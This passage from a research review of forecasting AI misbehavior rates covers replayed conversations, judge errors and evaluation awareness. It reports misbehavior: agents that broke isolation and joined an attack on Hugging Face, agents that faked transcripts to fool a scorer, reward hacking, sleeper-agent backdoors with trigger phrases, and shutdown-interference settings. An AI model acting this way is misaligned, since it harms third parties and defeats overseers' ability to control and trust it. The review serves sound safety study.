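The researchers had planned a formal test of whether simulation beats the assumption that a new model will behave like the last one. For each behavior, they scored a forecast rate p by

−[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

where K of the N real replies showed the behavior. A lower score means that the real count was less surprising under the forecast. Simulation had the lower score for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly higher. If chance alone had decided which method came out ahead on each behavior, simulation would have done at least this well 66% of the time (p = 0.66). The test therefore gives no evidence of an overall gain.

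This score gives common behaviors much more weight than rare ones. Inventing facts counted against simulation about 70 times as much as extremism counted in its favor, even though GPT-5.2's rate for extremism was too low by a factor of five. Without invented facts, the average would have favored simulation. Because a few behaviors dominate the result, a test of 20 behaviors cannot show which method is better.

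Williams and colleagues emphasize the 11 behaviors whose real rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Simulation had a smaller multiplicative error than a baseline that assumes no change from the previous model's rates for eight of these, but for only three of the other nine. Part of this contrast comes from the split itself, because the baseline must be off by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group and by less than that in the second. A developer also does not know before release which group a behavior will fall into. Still, developers most need to know about large changes, and they cannot predict these from the previous model's rates alone.

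### What the researchers fixed in advance

The GPT-5.4 test deserves the most weight because the researchers registered their forecasts before looking at the results. According to the paper, only the first version of the forecasts came before the release. The researchers registered it on March 6, 2026, along with the 20 behaviors, the measurement period, the scoring rule and the statistical tests. But the measurement period, March 12 to 26, began seven days after the release, which implies that GPT-5.4 came out on March 5. Either way, they registered the first version before the measurement period began.

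The researchers then made the replays more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. They kept the rest of the plan the same. By then the model had been public for weeks and the measurement period was over, but the team did not look at the real rates until April 21. After seeing them, the team found two mistakes in the baselines, both of which had made simulation look better by comparison. One was a programming error in the estimates from Challenging Prompts. The other was GPT-5.2's rate for invented facts, which someone had entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

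| Version | Better than GPT-5.2's rates | p-value | Better than Challenging Prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of March 6 | 11 of 20 behaviors | 0.64 | 7 of 9 behaviors | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of April 20 | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections to the baselines | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The researchers converted Challenging Prompts scores into rates by fitting a line for each behavior to the test scores and real rates of three earlier models. The comparison with this baseline looks strongest in the second row, before the corrections. The researchers warn against treating the final p-value of 0.047 as confirmation, since they corrected the data after seeing the outcomes. Only the forecasts in the first row were made before the release, and they did not clearly beat either baseline.

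### Unrealistic replays and changed conversations

A forecast can fail because the replay does not reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. It can also fail because people's conversations change between the old model and the new one. Williams and colleagues separated these causes after the release by having GPT-5.4 reply to its own real conversations as well as to the older ones from GPT-5.2:

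forecast / real rate = (forecast / replay of own conversations) × (replay of own conversations / real rate)

Only the conversations differ in the first ratio on the right, and only the environment differs in the second. Suppose a behavior's real rate is 20 per 100,000 replies. Replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 10, and replaying the older ones gives 15. The older conversations raise the estimate by a factor of 1.5 and the unrealistic environment halves it, so the forecast is 75% of the real rate. Because the two errors partly cancel, the forecast's accuracy overstates how realistic the simulation is.

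Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the environment. With a perfectly realistic environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they used different software from the system that serves real users, and they have since fixed this.

However, the fix did not remove the typical error. In its system card for GPT-5.6, a safety report published with the model, OpenAI repeated the check by having GPT-5.5 reply to its own conversations. The median error was again 1.5, and several of the differences were too large to be explained by chance.

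If simulations of successive models are distorted in similar ways, comparing them cancels much of the error. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, well below the real rates of 56.0 and 63.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the ratio of the simulated rates (36.5/37.6) gives a forecast of about 54 for GPT-5.4, much closer to its real rate than the simulated rate was. The GPT-5.6 card compares simulations with each other for this reason, though it reports relative changes without converting them into rates.

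Changes in conversations may be harder to fix, since no one can replay conversations that have not happened yet. They were a smaller problem in this study, but all the models were closely related. The paper suggests using the most recent traffic, because rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions. The GPT-5.2 conversations behind the GPT-5.4 forecast ended on January 31, nearly six weeks before the measurement period began.

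### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay private ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat could replace them. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in each of 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average multiplicative error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would show a behavior more often 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

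*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That accuracy is enough to tell a common problem from a very rare one, but not to detect a doubling of the rate.

The predictions were much worse for six behaviors connected with tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tool results. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these than for the other categories. A few extreme cases probably account for that figure, because they also report an average error of only 3.6 for the eight misalignment categories, which include these six. WildChat has few conversations involving tools or longer tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting.

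Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's private reasoning. This reasoning helps a judge recognize, for example, that a model knew a claim was false. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for misalignment categories from 3.6 to 4.0 and roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies by how often GPT-5.4 judged their replies to be misaligned. For 11 of the models, they could compare this ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for staging high-stakes test conversations, and the two were nearly identical. The agreement does not validate any forecast rates, because the researchers had no real usage data from the other companies. They also note that both rankings may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up, and that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI models.

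### Replaying tasks that use tools

Replaying a coding task is harder, because each step may depend on earlier commands and on files and websites that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would also risk the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model make up the result of each tool call. This second model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only versions of online services.

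The researchers tested the simulator on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model was shown a real and a simulated ending for the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time with none of the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had tuned the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so simulated endings may be easier to identify on new tasks. In later system cards, which used newer models as the judge, the judge picked the simulated ending in about 42% of comparisons.

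When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, its rates of misaligned behavior were close to those in real use. This shows the replay was fairly realistic, but it does not test a forecast for a new model.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has kept publishing forecasts but has checked few of them. It based its GPT-5.5 forecasts on GPT-5.4 conversations and cautioned that both user traffic and its own processing change over time. It never fairly compared those forecasts with the rates seen after release because, according to the GPT-5.6 card, it had since changed the simulation too much.

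The best later evidence comes from coding tasks. Before GPT-5.6's public release, simulation predicted that the model would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use. This supports the method, but the card's account of the check does not give figures for the predicted and observed increases. Some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of a nearly final version of GPT-5.6, which made the tasks more representative than if they had all come from the previous model's traffic.

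OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) forecasts a large drop in seriously misaligned actions from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra. In 54,218 replayed coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 such actions by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6, a 53% reduction (95% interval roughly 30% to 70% if the flags are independent). Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% of the original tasks, so its behavior in the replays may be less representative. The card gives no matching rate from Astra's real use. No other developer appears to have published a comparable check of its forecasts against real use.

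### Behaviors too rare to count

According to OpenAI, the method cannot be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The samples from each of the earlier models contained roughly 200,000 conversations, so a behavior at that rate would appear only once on average. Estimating a rate to within about 30% takes ten occurrences, which in a sample of this size means a rate of 1 in 20,000. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, a behavior at the 1-in-200,000 limit would still occur about 12,500 times a day.

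Finding an unknown kind of misbehavior is harder than counting a known one, and the audit has had only one real success. In a simulation of GPT-5.1, it would have found calculator hacking, the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI noticed across these releases. However, the researchers established this after the fact, and the behavior was fairly common.

For much rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling. The tester divides conversations into groups, or strata, samples more heavily from the riskier ones, and then weights each group's failure rate by its share of real traffic:

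overall rate = (share of group 1 × rate in group 1) + (share of group 2 × rate in group 2) + …

Suppose that 1% of conversations involve an agent with permission to delete files, and the model makes a disastrous deletion in 1 in 10,000 of them. If it never does so elsewhere, the overall rate is one in a million. An ordinary sample of 200,000 conversations has an 82% chance of containing no such failure. A tester who instead takes 100,000 conversations from each group should see about ten, all in the risky group. The estimate is then

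0.01 × 10/100,000 + 0.99 × 0/100,000 = 1 in a million

with a typical error of about 32%. Ordinary sampling would need 10 million conversations to be as precise.

Reweighting reduces the number of conversations needed only if the tester knows where the failures are. Finding no failures in 100,000 conversations from the other group is still compatible with a rate of 3 in 100,000 there, which would make the overall rate about 30 times the estimate. This upper limit is twice as high as it would be after 200,000 ordinary conversations with no failures, because the tester has drawn half of the sample from 1% of the traffic. Reweighting also doesn't help if a new model can do things its predecessor could not. Williams and colleagues warn that old conversations may never prompt the failures that such abilities make possible, however the tester samples them.

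## What happens when labels are wrong, failures cluster or conditions change?

OpenAI used the same judges to count misbehavior before and after each release. If a judge makes the same mistakes in both counts, the forecast looks accurate even though both numbers are wrong. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their rates describe what the judges flagged, and that the judges may make mistakes. Because the rates are so low, even rare mistakes can distort them. The forecast for calculator hacking was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and a judge that wrongly flagged 2 of every 100,000 harmless replies would produce a higher rate than that even if no calculator hacking occurred.

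### When almost every flag is false

Suppose a behavior occurs once in 100,000 outputs, and the judge flags 90% of real cases but also 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs. In a million outputs, the judge would flag nine of the ten real cases and about 1,000 harmless outputs. About 99% of the flags would be false, and the flagged rate would be about 100 times the true rate.

Let r be the judge's recall (the share of real cases it flags), f its false-positive rate, and θ the true rate of the behavior. Then

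flagged rate = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (flagged rate − f) / (r − f)

Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for screening tests since 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language model judges. In the example, the formula converts the flagged rate of 0.00100899 to the true rate of 1 in 100,000.

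It does so only because the example gives the exact value of f. In practice, testers estimate f by running the judge on outputs that people have confirmed to be harmless. With 100,000 such outputs, they would see about 100 false alarms, and their estimate of f would typically be off by 0.0001. If they estimate f as 0.0009, the corrected rate is 12 in 100,000. If they estimate it as 0.0011, the corrected rate is minus 10 in 100,000, which is impossible.

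Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. They give the variance of the corrected rate as

Var(θ) ≈ [Var(flagged rate) + θ² × Var(r) + (1 − θ)² × Var(f)] / (r − f)²

When θ is tiny, the θ² factor makes uncertainty about recall negligible, but uncertainty about false positives counts almost in full. In the example, reaching 10% precision would require about 1.2 billion outputs confirmed as harmless, even if the flagged rate had no error. People could reach the same precision without a judge by labeling 10 million random outputs.

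### Cheaper ways to handle judge errors

People can instead read only the outputs the judge flags, about 1,009 per million in the example. This removes the false alarms without anyone having to know f. Hughes and colleagues did this by hand for their attack results. But it doesn't find the cases the judge misses. If people also check 10,000 unflagged outputs and find nothing, the 3/m rule gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 for missed cases, which is 30 times the behavior's true rate.

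Recall can be very low in practice. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a judge for customer transaction agents that recognized only about a fifth of known failure patterns. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and the correction can't recover missed failures when the flagged rate is zero. If a tester knew that recall was 20%, no flags among m outputs would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 15/m instead of 3/m. If recall is unknown, the tester needs human labels to set any upper limit.

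Another option is to narrow the search before applying the correction. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which counts mentions of pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports, warns that the corrected count becomes meaningless when only about one report in a thousand is a real case. It therefore applies the correction only to reports selected by a first-stage search, about 78% of which were real cases. The correction is stable on those reports, but it cannot recover cases that the first search missed.

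Several judges can also vote on each output. If three judges each wrongly flag 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs, and their errors are independent, at least two will wrongly flag the same output only about 3 times per million harmless outputs. But real judges tend to make mistakes on the same borderline cases. For one Pinterest policy, Dobi and colleagues found that a majority vote of three language models had the same false-positive rate as its best members, though independent errors would usually have made it lower.

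*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) considers an alternative correction called PPI++. It starts with the rate people found in a small labeled sample, then adjusts for the difference between the judge's flag rates in that sample and a larger one. This works poorly for very rare behavior. If a behavior occurs once in 100,000 outputs, a labeled sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain no cases, so it cannot show how flags relate to real cases. PPI++ then gives the adjustment no weight and estimates a rate of zero.

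### False alarms can lower a forecast

Judge errors can lower a Gumbel-tail forecast even when they raise the measured probabilities. In the earlier example, the top 1% of test queries started at an elicitation probability of 0.0001 and the top 0.1% at 0.001, so the forecast for the worst of a million queries was 0.05. A judge with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would change those measurements to about 0.0011 and 0.0019. Both are too high, but the second is now less than twice the first instead of ten times as large, so the line is flatter and the forecast falls to 0.008.

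Missed cases distort the forecast less if the judge misses the same share on every query. With 50% recall and no false alarms, both measurements halve and the forecast falls only to 0.03. Errors that vary between queries are harder to predict. If a few harmless queries tend to produce borderline answers, they may fill the top ten and determine the fitted line. Since the method uses only those ten queries, a developer can have people check the flagged outputs from each one before fitting the line.

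### Failures that arrive together

Even with perfect labels, an average rate does not show how failures are spread over time. At a rate of one failure per million uses, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is 63% if failures are independent. If failures come only in groups of 100, the average rate is the same, but the chance of any failure drops to about 1%, and each event consists of 100 failures.

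| Failures per group | Chance of any in a million uses | Highest rate compatible with 3 million clean uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1 in a million |
| 10 | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |

The last column assumes that the test has the same grouping as the deployment. Three million uses in groups of 100 amount to only 30,000 independent trials, so the 3/m rule gives a limit of 1 in 10,000. When failures within a group are only partly linked, with correlation ρ, a test of m uses in groups of g is worth about

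m / (1 + (g − 1) × ρ)

independent uses. With groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, 3 million uses are worth about 275,000. A test made of single, unrelated queries avoids this loss, but it gives no warning that failures will cluster in deployment.

A large cluster of failures occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. The evaluation organization METR sent investigators to OpenAI, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found. OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

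The agents' decisions were far from independent. METR looked at 533 agents that were active on the shared message board around the time of the attack. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours, after one agent reported a breakthrough and another confirmed it. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task but joined because they thought it would help their peers.

They also shared several causes. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model. Many had tasks they could not complete as instructed, which led them to look for ways to cheat. All the agents could also reach the same software repository, where they left their messages.

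If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, 2.3% of them joined the attack. If the agents had acted independently, repeating the launch would produce between about 650 and 750 attackers 95% of the time. That range is far too narrow, because almost every agent on the board took part after the first agent's discovery, and there might have been no attack without it. A test that ran one agent at a time, with no way to reach the others, would have found no joint attacks.

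Multiplying one agent's harm by 700 would also be misleading, because METR concluded that the group reached milestones that even long-running single agents probably could not have. The scale of the coordination is clear, but some details may be wrong because the investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

For risks of this kind, a developer can count whole launches instead of agents. If 50 large launches pass without a joint attack, the 3/m rule gives an upper limit of 6% on the rate per launch, no matter how many agents each launch contained. To lower that limit, the developer needs more launches without a joint attack, or changes that remove the common causes.

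### The same request in other words

A forecast also depends on which queries people send, and small changes in wording can matter a lot. Angell and colleagues tested 25 rewrites of each harmful request. Each rewrite asked for the same thing in plain language, with no attempt to get around a refusal. The table shows the estimated probability of a harmful answer for two requests they picked at random.

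| Subject of request | Model | Original wording | Riskiest rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demeaning someone over gender | Phi-4 | 5 in a trillion | 0.15% |
| Demeaning someone over gender | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7 million | 0.14% |
| Demeaning someone over gender | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |
| Spreading xenophobia | Phi-4 | 1 in 1.1 million | 19% |
| Spreading xenophobia | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 8 million | 28% |
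| Spreading xenophobia | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

The lowest estimates are uncertain because importance sampling can miss some forms of a harmful answer, but the high ones are more reliable. Angell and colleagues drew 100 ordinary outputs for the original and riskiest wordings of 100 requests. From the original wording to the riskiest, the share of requests with at least one harmful output rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B, so picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates does not fully explain the differences.

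The riskiest wording also varied between models. For the first request, it was different for each of the three models. For the second, it was the same for Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B but different for Llama. A list of dangerous wordings collected on an old model may therefore miss wordings that are dangerous for its successor.

A forecast accounts for differences in how users word requests if the test contains the same mix of wordings as the deployment, because the elicitation probabilities then reflect that mix. A test with only one wording per request omits this variation, and can make a model look safe on requests it would often answer if users phrased them slightly differently.

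### Users who learn from the answers

Users who adapt to the model's responses cause a deeper problem, because they change the mix of queries. Suppose 1 wording in 1,000 produces a harmful answer half the time and the others never do. Among 100,000 randomly chosen queries, about 100 will use a dangerous wording, so the forecast is about 50 harmful answers. If people share a wording that worked until it makes up 10% of the traffic, those 10,000 copies will produce about 5,000 harmful answers, 100 times the forecast.

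The model has not changed, and its worst-query risk is still 0.5. But the behavior frequency (with a threshold just below 0.5) has risen from 0.1% to about 10%. Copying therefore invalidates a forecast of how often harm occurs, though a forecast of the worst-query risk can still hold.

The forecast of worst-query risk can also be too low when users improve their queries step by step, because the number of queries sent no longer shows how far into the tail they have gone. The splitting method described earlier, which searches in this way, can reach a one-in-a-million query with about 5,500 queries. In the Gumbel-tail example, the forecast for 5,500 random queries is 0.004, but a search that reached the one-in-a-million level would find a query at about 0.05. A user who sees only flat refusals would search less efficiently, since refusals reveal little about which wording came closest.

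Jones and colleagues limited their misuse experiments to adversaries who do not adapt, so they did not measure how accurate their forecasts are for adversaries who do. They suggest using data from a small beta test to make test queries more realistic, but acknowledge that this cannot account for changes over time. They also propose that developers continue forecasting after release by tracking the highest elicitation probabilities in incoming traffic and refitting the line as new queries arrive. This would make outdated queries less of a problem, although a prompt could still spread among users faster than the developer updates the forecast.

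### Recognizing a test

The last source of error is that a model may notice it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured this using GPT-5.2 on real conversations, on replays of its own conversations, and on six groups of traditional tests.

In the first measurement, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each finished conversation as a test or ordinary use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mislabeled as tests often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

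This shows that the clues can be found, but not that the model thinks about them while it works. The other two measurements used monitors that read the model's reasoning. One monitor looked for explicit statements that the model was in an alignment test, and the other looked for metagaming, which means reasoning about how someone will oversee or score the work.

| Source | Labeled as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
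|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the scoring) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The 26.8% figure comes almost entirely from one set of tests about sabotaging safety evaluations. That set supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 scheming samples, and 44% of its samples mentioned a test. The rate was below 1% in 10 of the 15 scheming sets, even though the detector recognized nearly all of their samples when prompted.

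Replays come much closer to real use on all three measures. However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations here, and such replays are easier to make realistic than replays with a new model. The gap between replays and real use was much wider in the GPT-6 Astra coding replays described earlier.

### Behaving differently because of it

A model's recognition of tests affects a forecast only if it changes what the model does. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks when it takes them to be real, and once in 10,000 when it thinks they are tests. A traditional evaluation that it always recognizes will give a rate ten times too low, and adding queries will make that estimate more precise without correcting it. If the model instead takes 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones to be tests, its misbehavior rates on the two will agree to within 1%.

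To measure the size of this effect, a tester would have to keep the task the same, change only the signs that it is a test, and compare the model's behavior. Williams and colleagues instead had monitors rate, from 0 to 100, how much metagaming (reasoning about tests or oversight) influenced the model's decisions. The average rating was 50.5 in the scheming tests and 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests, but only 0.08 in real conversations.

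Most of that gap reflects how often metagaming occurred. If samples without it scored zero, samples with it averaged about 82 in the scheming tests, 96 in the reward-hacking tests and 67 in real conversations. The monitors therefore rated its influence as strong when it appeared. But they relied on the model's written reasoning, which may not show what caused its decision. The ratings also do not measure whether metagaming made the model behave better or worse.

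The Hugging Face incident gives more direct evidence that beliefs about a test can shape behavior. The agents knew they were working on a benchmark, and many had concluded from its published description that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject improper solutions. According to METR, OpenAI had not set up such a check. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% faked some entries in small trials. Where the agents explained their reasons, their stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

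In this case, thinking about the test made behavior worse, whereas concerns about evaluation awareness usually focus on models that behave better when they know they are being tested. A developer therefore cannot assume that the real failure rate is higher than the measured one. Discarding samples in which the model mentions a test does not solve the problem, because those samples may involve the most suspicious or dangerous tasks, and the rest would no longer represent the original mix of tasks.

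## Does an accurate forecast show what a model is disposed to do?

An accurate forecast gives the rate at which a model will misbehave on one stream of queries. A propensity is how likely the model is to behave in a given way across the situations it meets, including kinds that no tester has sampled. Even if OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 had matched the real rates exactly, a developer would need a longer argument to conclude that the model has little tendency to deceive users, and data can test some steps of that argument much better than others.

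| Step in the argument | What data can test | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The model misbehaved at certain rates in the sampled situations | Bigger samples and human checks of the judge reduce the error | Failures that neither the judge nor people recognize |
| Situations after release resemble the sampled ones | Recent traffic shows how the common kinds of query are changing | Kinds too rare to appear in a sample, and events that have not happened yet |
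| The model responds to both in the same way | Replays show whether rates agree on situations of the same kind | Reactions to a feature that the sample lacked |
| The model's rates will therefore carry over | Monitoring shows the rates for a given period | Later periods and new uses |

Agreement between predicted and observed rates supports these steps only as a group, and only for the kinds of situation that arose. The model may still respond differently after release because it recognizes tests, or because it reacts to some rare feature of a query that the sample lacked.

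### A condition that arises once in 10 million queries

Suppose a model misbehaves every time a certain condition holds, and the condition holds in one query in 10 million. On all other queries, it has the low elicitation probabilities of the earlier Gumbel-tail example. The chance that a 1,000-query test contains the condition is

1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000 ≈ 0.0001, or 0.01%.

The other 99.99% of the time, the results look the same as they would for a model with no such condition. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, the condition would arise about 250 times a day.

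The Gumbel-tail method cannot make up for this, because the ten riskiest ordinary queries show only how often unusual wording gets past the model's normal refusals, which is a different cause of failure. In the earlier example, the line gives a worst-query risk of 0.11 among 10 million queries. A deployment of that size has a 63% chance of including the condition, which would raise the worst-query risk to 1. The forecast would then be too low by a factor of nine but still count as correct to within a factor of ten. The forecast of behavior frequency would be much worse, because the line predicts that one query in 100 billion has an elicitation probability above 0.5, when the true figure is at least one in 10 million.

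A good record on past forecasts adds little reassurance, because the data used to check them would rarely contain the condition. Each of the 90,000-query deployment sets of Jones and colleagues would have a 0.9% chance of containing it, and a replay of 200,000 conversations would have a 2% chance.

Suppose a developer believes before testing that there is a 1% chance of such a condition. That chance should fall only to 0.9999% after 1,000 clean queries, to about 0.91% after a million, and to about 0.05% after 30 million. These figures assume that the condition arises as often in testing as in deployment. If the condition is a sign that the model is no longer in a test, testing will not include it, however many queries the developer runs.

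### Models with hidden triggers

Researchers have built models like this on purpose. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues described sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears, and another group released an open reconstruction based on Llama-2-7B. That model repeats a hostile sentence when a prompt begins with one exact string, and otherwise acts as a helpful assistant. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied a detection method to it and found phrases close to the trigger, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the behavior. A prompt can therefore be worded much like a trigger without producing the failure a forecaster would need to see. The phrases may still have made that failure slightly more likely, since the paper reports only that they did not produce it.

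*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes small models that agree with a user's wrong suggestion nearly every time a short trigger phrase comes before a factual question. Without the phrase, they answer about 88% of questions correctly, as they would if they had no backdoor. A tester who never used the phrase could accurately forecast the 12% error rate without learning that the phrase makes the models agree with wrong suggestions.

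Exact trigger phrases are artificial, but less contrived training can also produce conditional behavior. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on a mix of harmful and harmless examples. They asked the models eight open-ended questions, 100 times each, and then repeated the questions with a cue related to the harmful examples. The first row of the table covers a single question, and the other rows average over all eight.

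| Harmful training data | Cue | Model | Misaligned answers without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful fish recipes (20% of the data) | A fishing trip | GPT-4o | 0% | 8.7% |
| Insecure code (20%) | Instruction to format the answer like code | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code (20%) | Instruction to format the answer like code | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | Mention of preparing a class | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |
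| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | Instruction to format the answer like code | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |

By the 3/m rule, 800 clean answers to the standard questions put an upper bound of about 0.4% on the failure rate for those questions. The rate on the fishing question was more than 20 times that bound. But GPT-4o models trained on the teaching data gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the same cue.

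These conditions are much easier to find than an exact string, because many ordinary queries meet them. Suppose 1 message in 1,000 mentions fishing, and the model gives a misaligned answer to 8.7% of those messages. A standard 1,000-query benchmark would have only about an 8% chance of catching the problem, but a replay of 200,000 realistic conversations should contain about 17 cases.

Other cues are hard to guess. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that gave it a hidden Adolf Hitler persona and included an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. The instruction was meant to explain the persona away. Most of the models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, but they did so nearly every time when it was present. They also did so at substantial rates when given the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected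 character. When told to be funny when roleplaying, some models never took on the persona and others did so 90% of the time, although they differed only in the random seed used in training. A forecast for one of these models could be badly wrong for another.

These experiments show that hidden conditions are possible, but not how often normal development produces them. Dubiński and colleagues describe their setup as small-scale and artificial, but argue that it is still relevant to real training, where any harmful examples that slip in will be mixed with harmless ones.

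### Failures that give early warning

Many observed failures, unlike a hidden switch, first show up as small elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues' forecasts work when these small probabilities have the same causes as the large ones. Many of their forecasts are accurate, which suggests that this is common.

There is also evidence that misbehavior responds to context in a regular way. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated settings, such as an assistant on Slack, a workplace messaging service, that picked out important messages for a chief executive and could suppress one recommending its own discontinuation. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, varied 12 features of the settings independently. They then fitted a model in which each feature multiplies the odds of misbehavior:

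odds = e^(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

Here b sets the starting odds and each c is the effect of one feature. A feature that doubles the odds raises a 1% rate to about 2%, or a 33% rate to 50%. If features combine this way, a behavior that is common in extreme settings should also occur in milder ones, with a small probability that a forecaster can detect. Giving the model a goal, or creating a conflict between its goals and people's, increased misbehavior in 92% of the cases where these features had a clear effect. The researchers take this consistency as a sign of a general propensity in the models rather than a quirk of one model or setting.

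A known tendency can also carry over from one set of tasks to another. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, measured tendencies such as risk aversion on one benchmark and successfully predicted behavior on held-out tasks. They had deliberately pushed the models toward one extreme or the other, so the result doesn't show that a test will reveal a hidden tendency.

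*EigenBench* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much a model's measured values depend on context. It scored the value alignment of five models, each under five personas set by a prompt. The persona explained 79% of the variance in scores and the model 21%. Some differences between models persisted across prompts, but a forecast made under one system prompt may be a poor guide to behavior under another.

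### Predicting without knowing the cause

A developer may not need to know why a model misbehaves. An insurer can predict how many houses will burn down next year without knowing the cause of each fire, as long as the mix of causes stays about the same. Similarly, a forecast of routine problems, such as made-up facts, in familiar traffic is useful if it has repeatedly been accurate, whatever causes those problems.

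The cause of a behavior matters when situations change. Järviniemi and colleagues give the example of a model that rarely interferes with its own shutdown. The model may have little tendency to preserve itself, or it may have little tendency to interfere with any procedure people have set up. Both explanations fit the low rate, but they predict different behavior when a threat to the model does not look like a shutdown procedure. To separate them, a tester can check whether the model interferes more often when interference would work than when it would not, as a model trying to preserve itself should.

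In the researchers' own data, whether an action would work had only a small effect. They count this as some evidence against the idea that consequences strongly drive the models' misbehavior, but note that the models may not have understood the difference. Even large effects were hard to interpret. In a setting where a user asked for an urgent email about buying computer chips, recent Claude models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict. When there was a conflict, they often asked the user for clarification instead, which could be reasonable caution.

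Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is behaviorist, meaning it relates circumstances to actions without an explicit account of the model's beliefs or goals. Their first versions of the settings typically produced no misbehavior, so they changed the settings until some appeared. The results may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

### Estimating risk from inside the model

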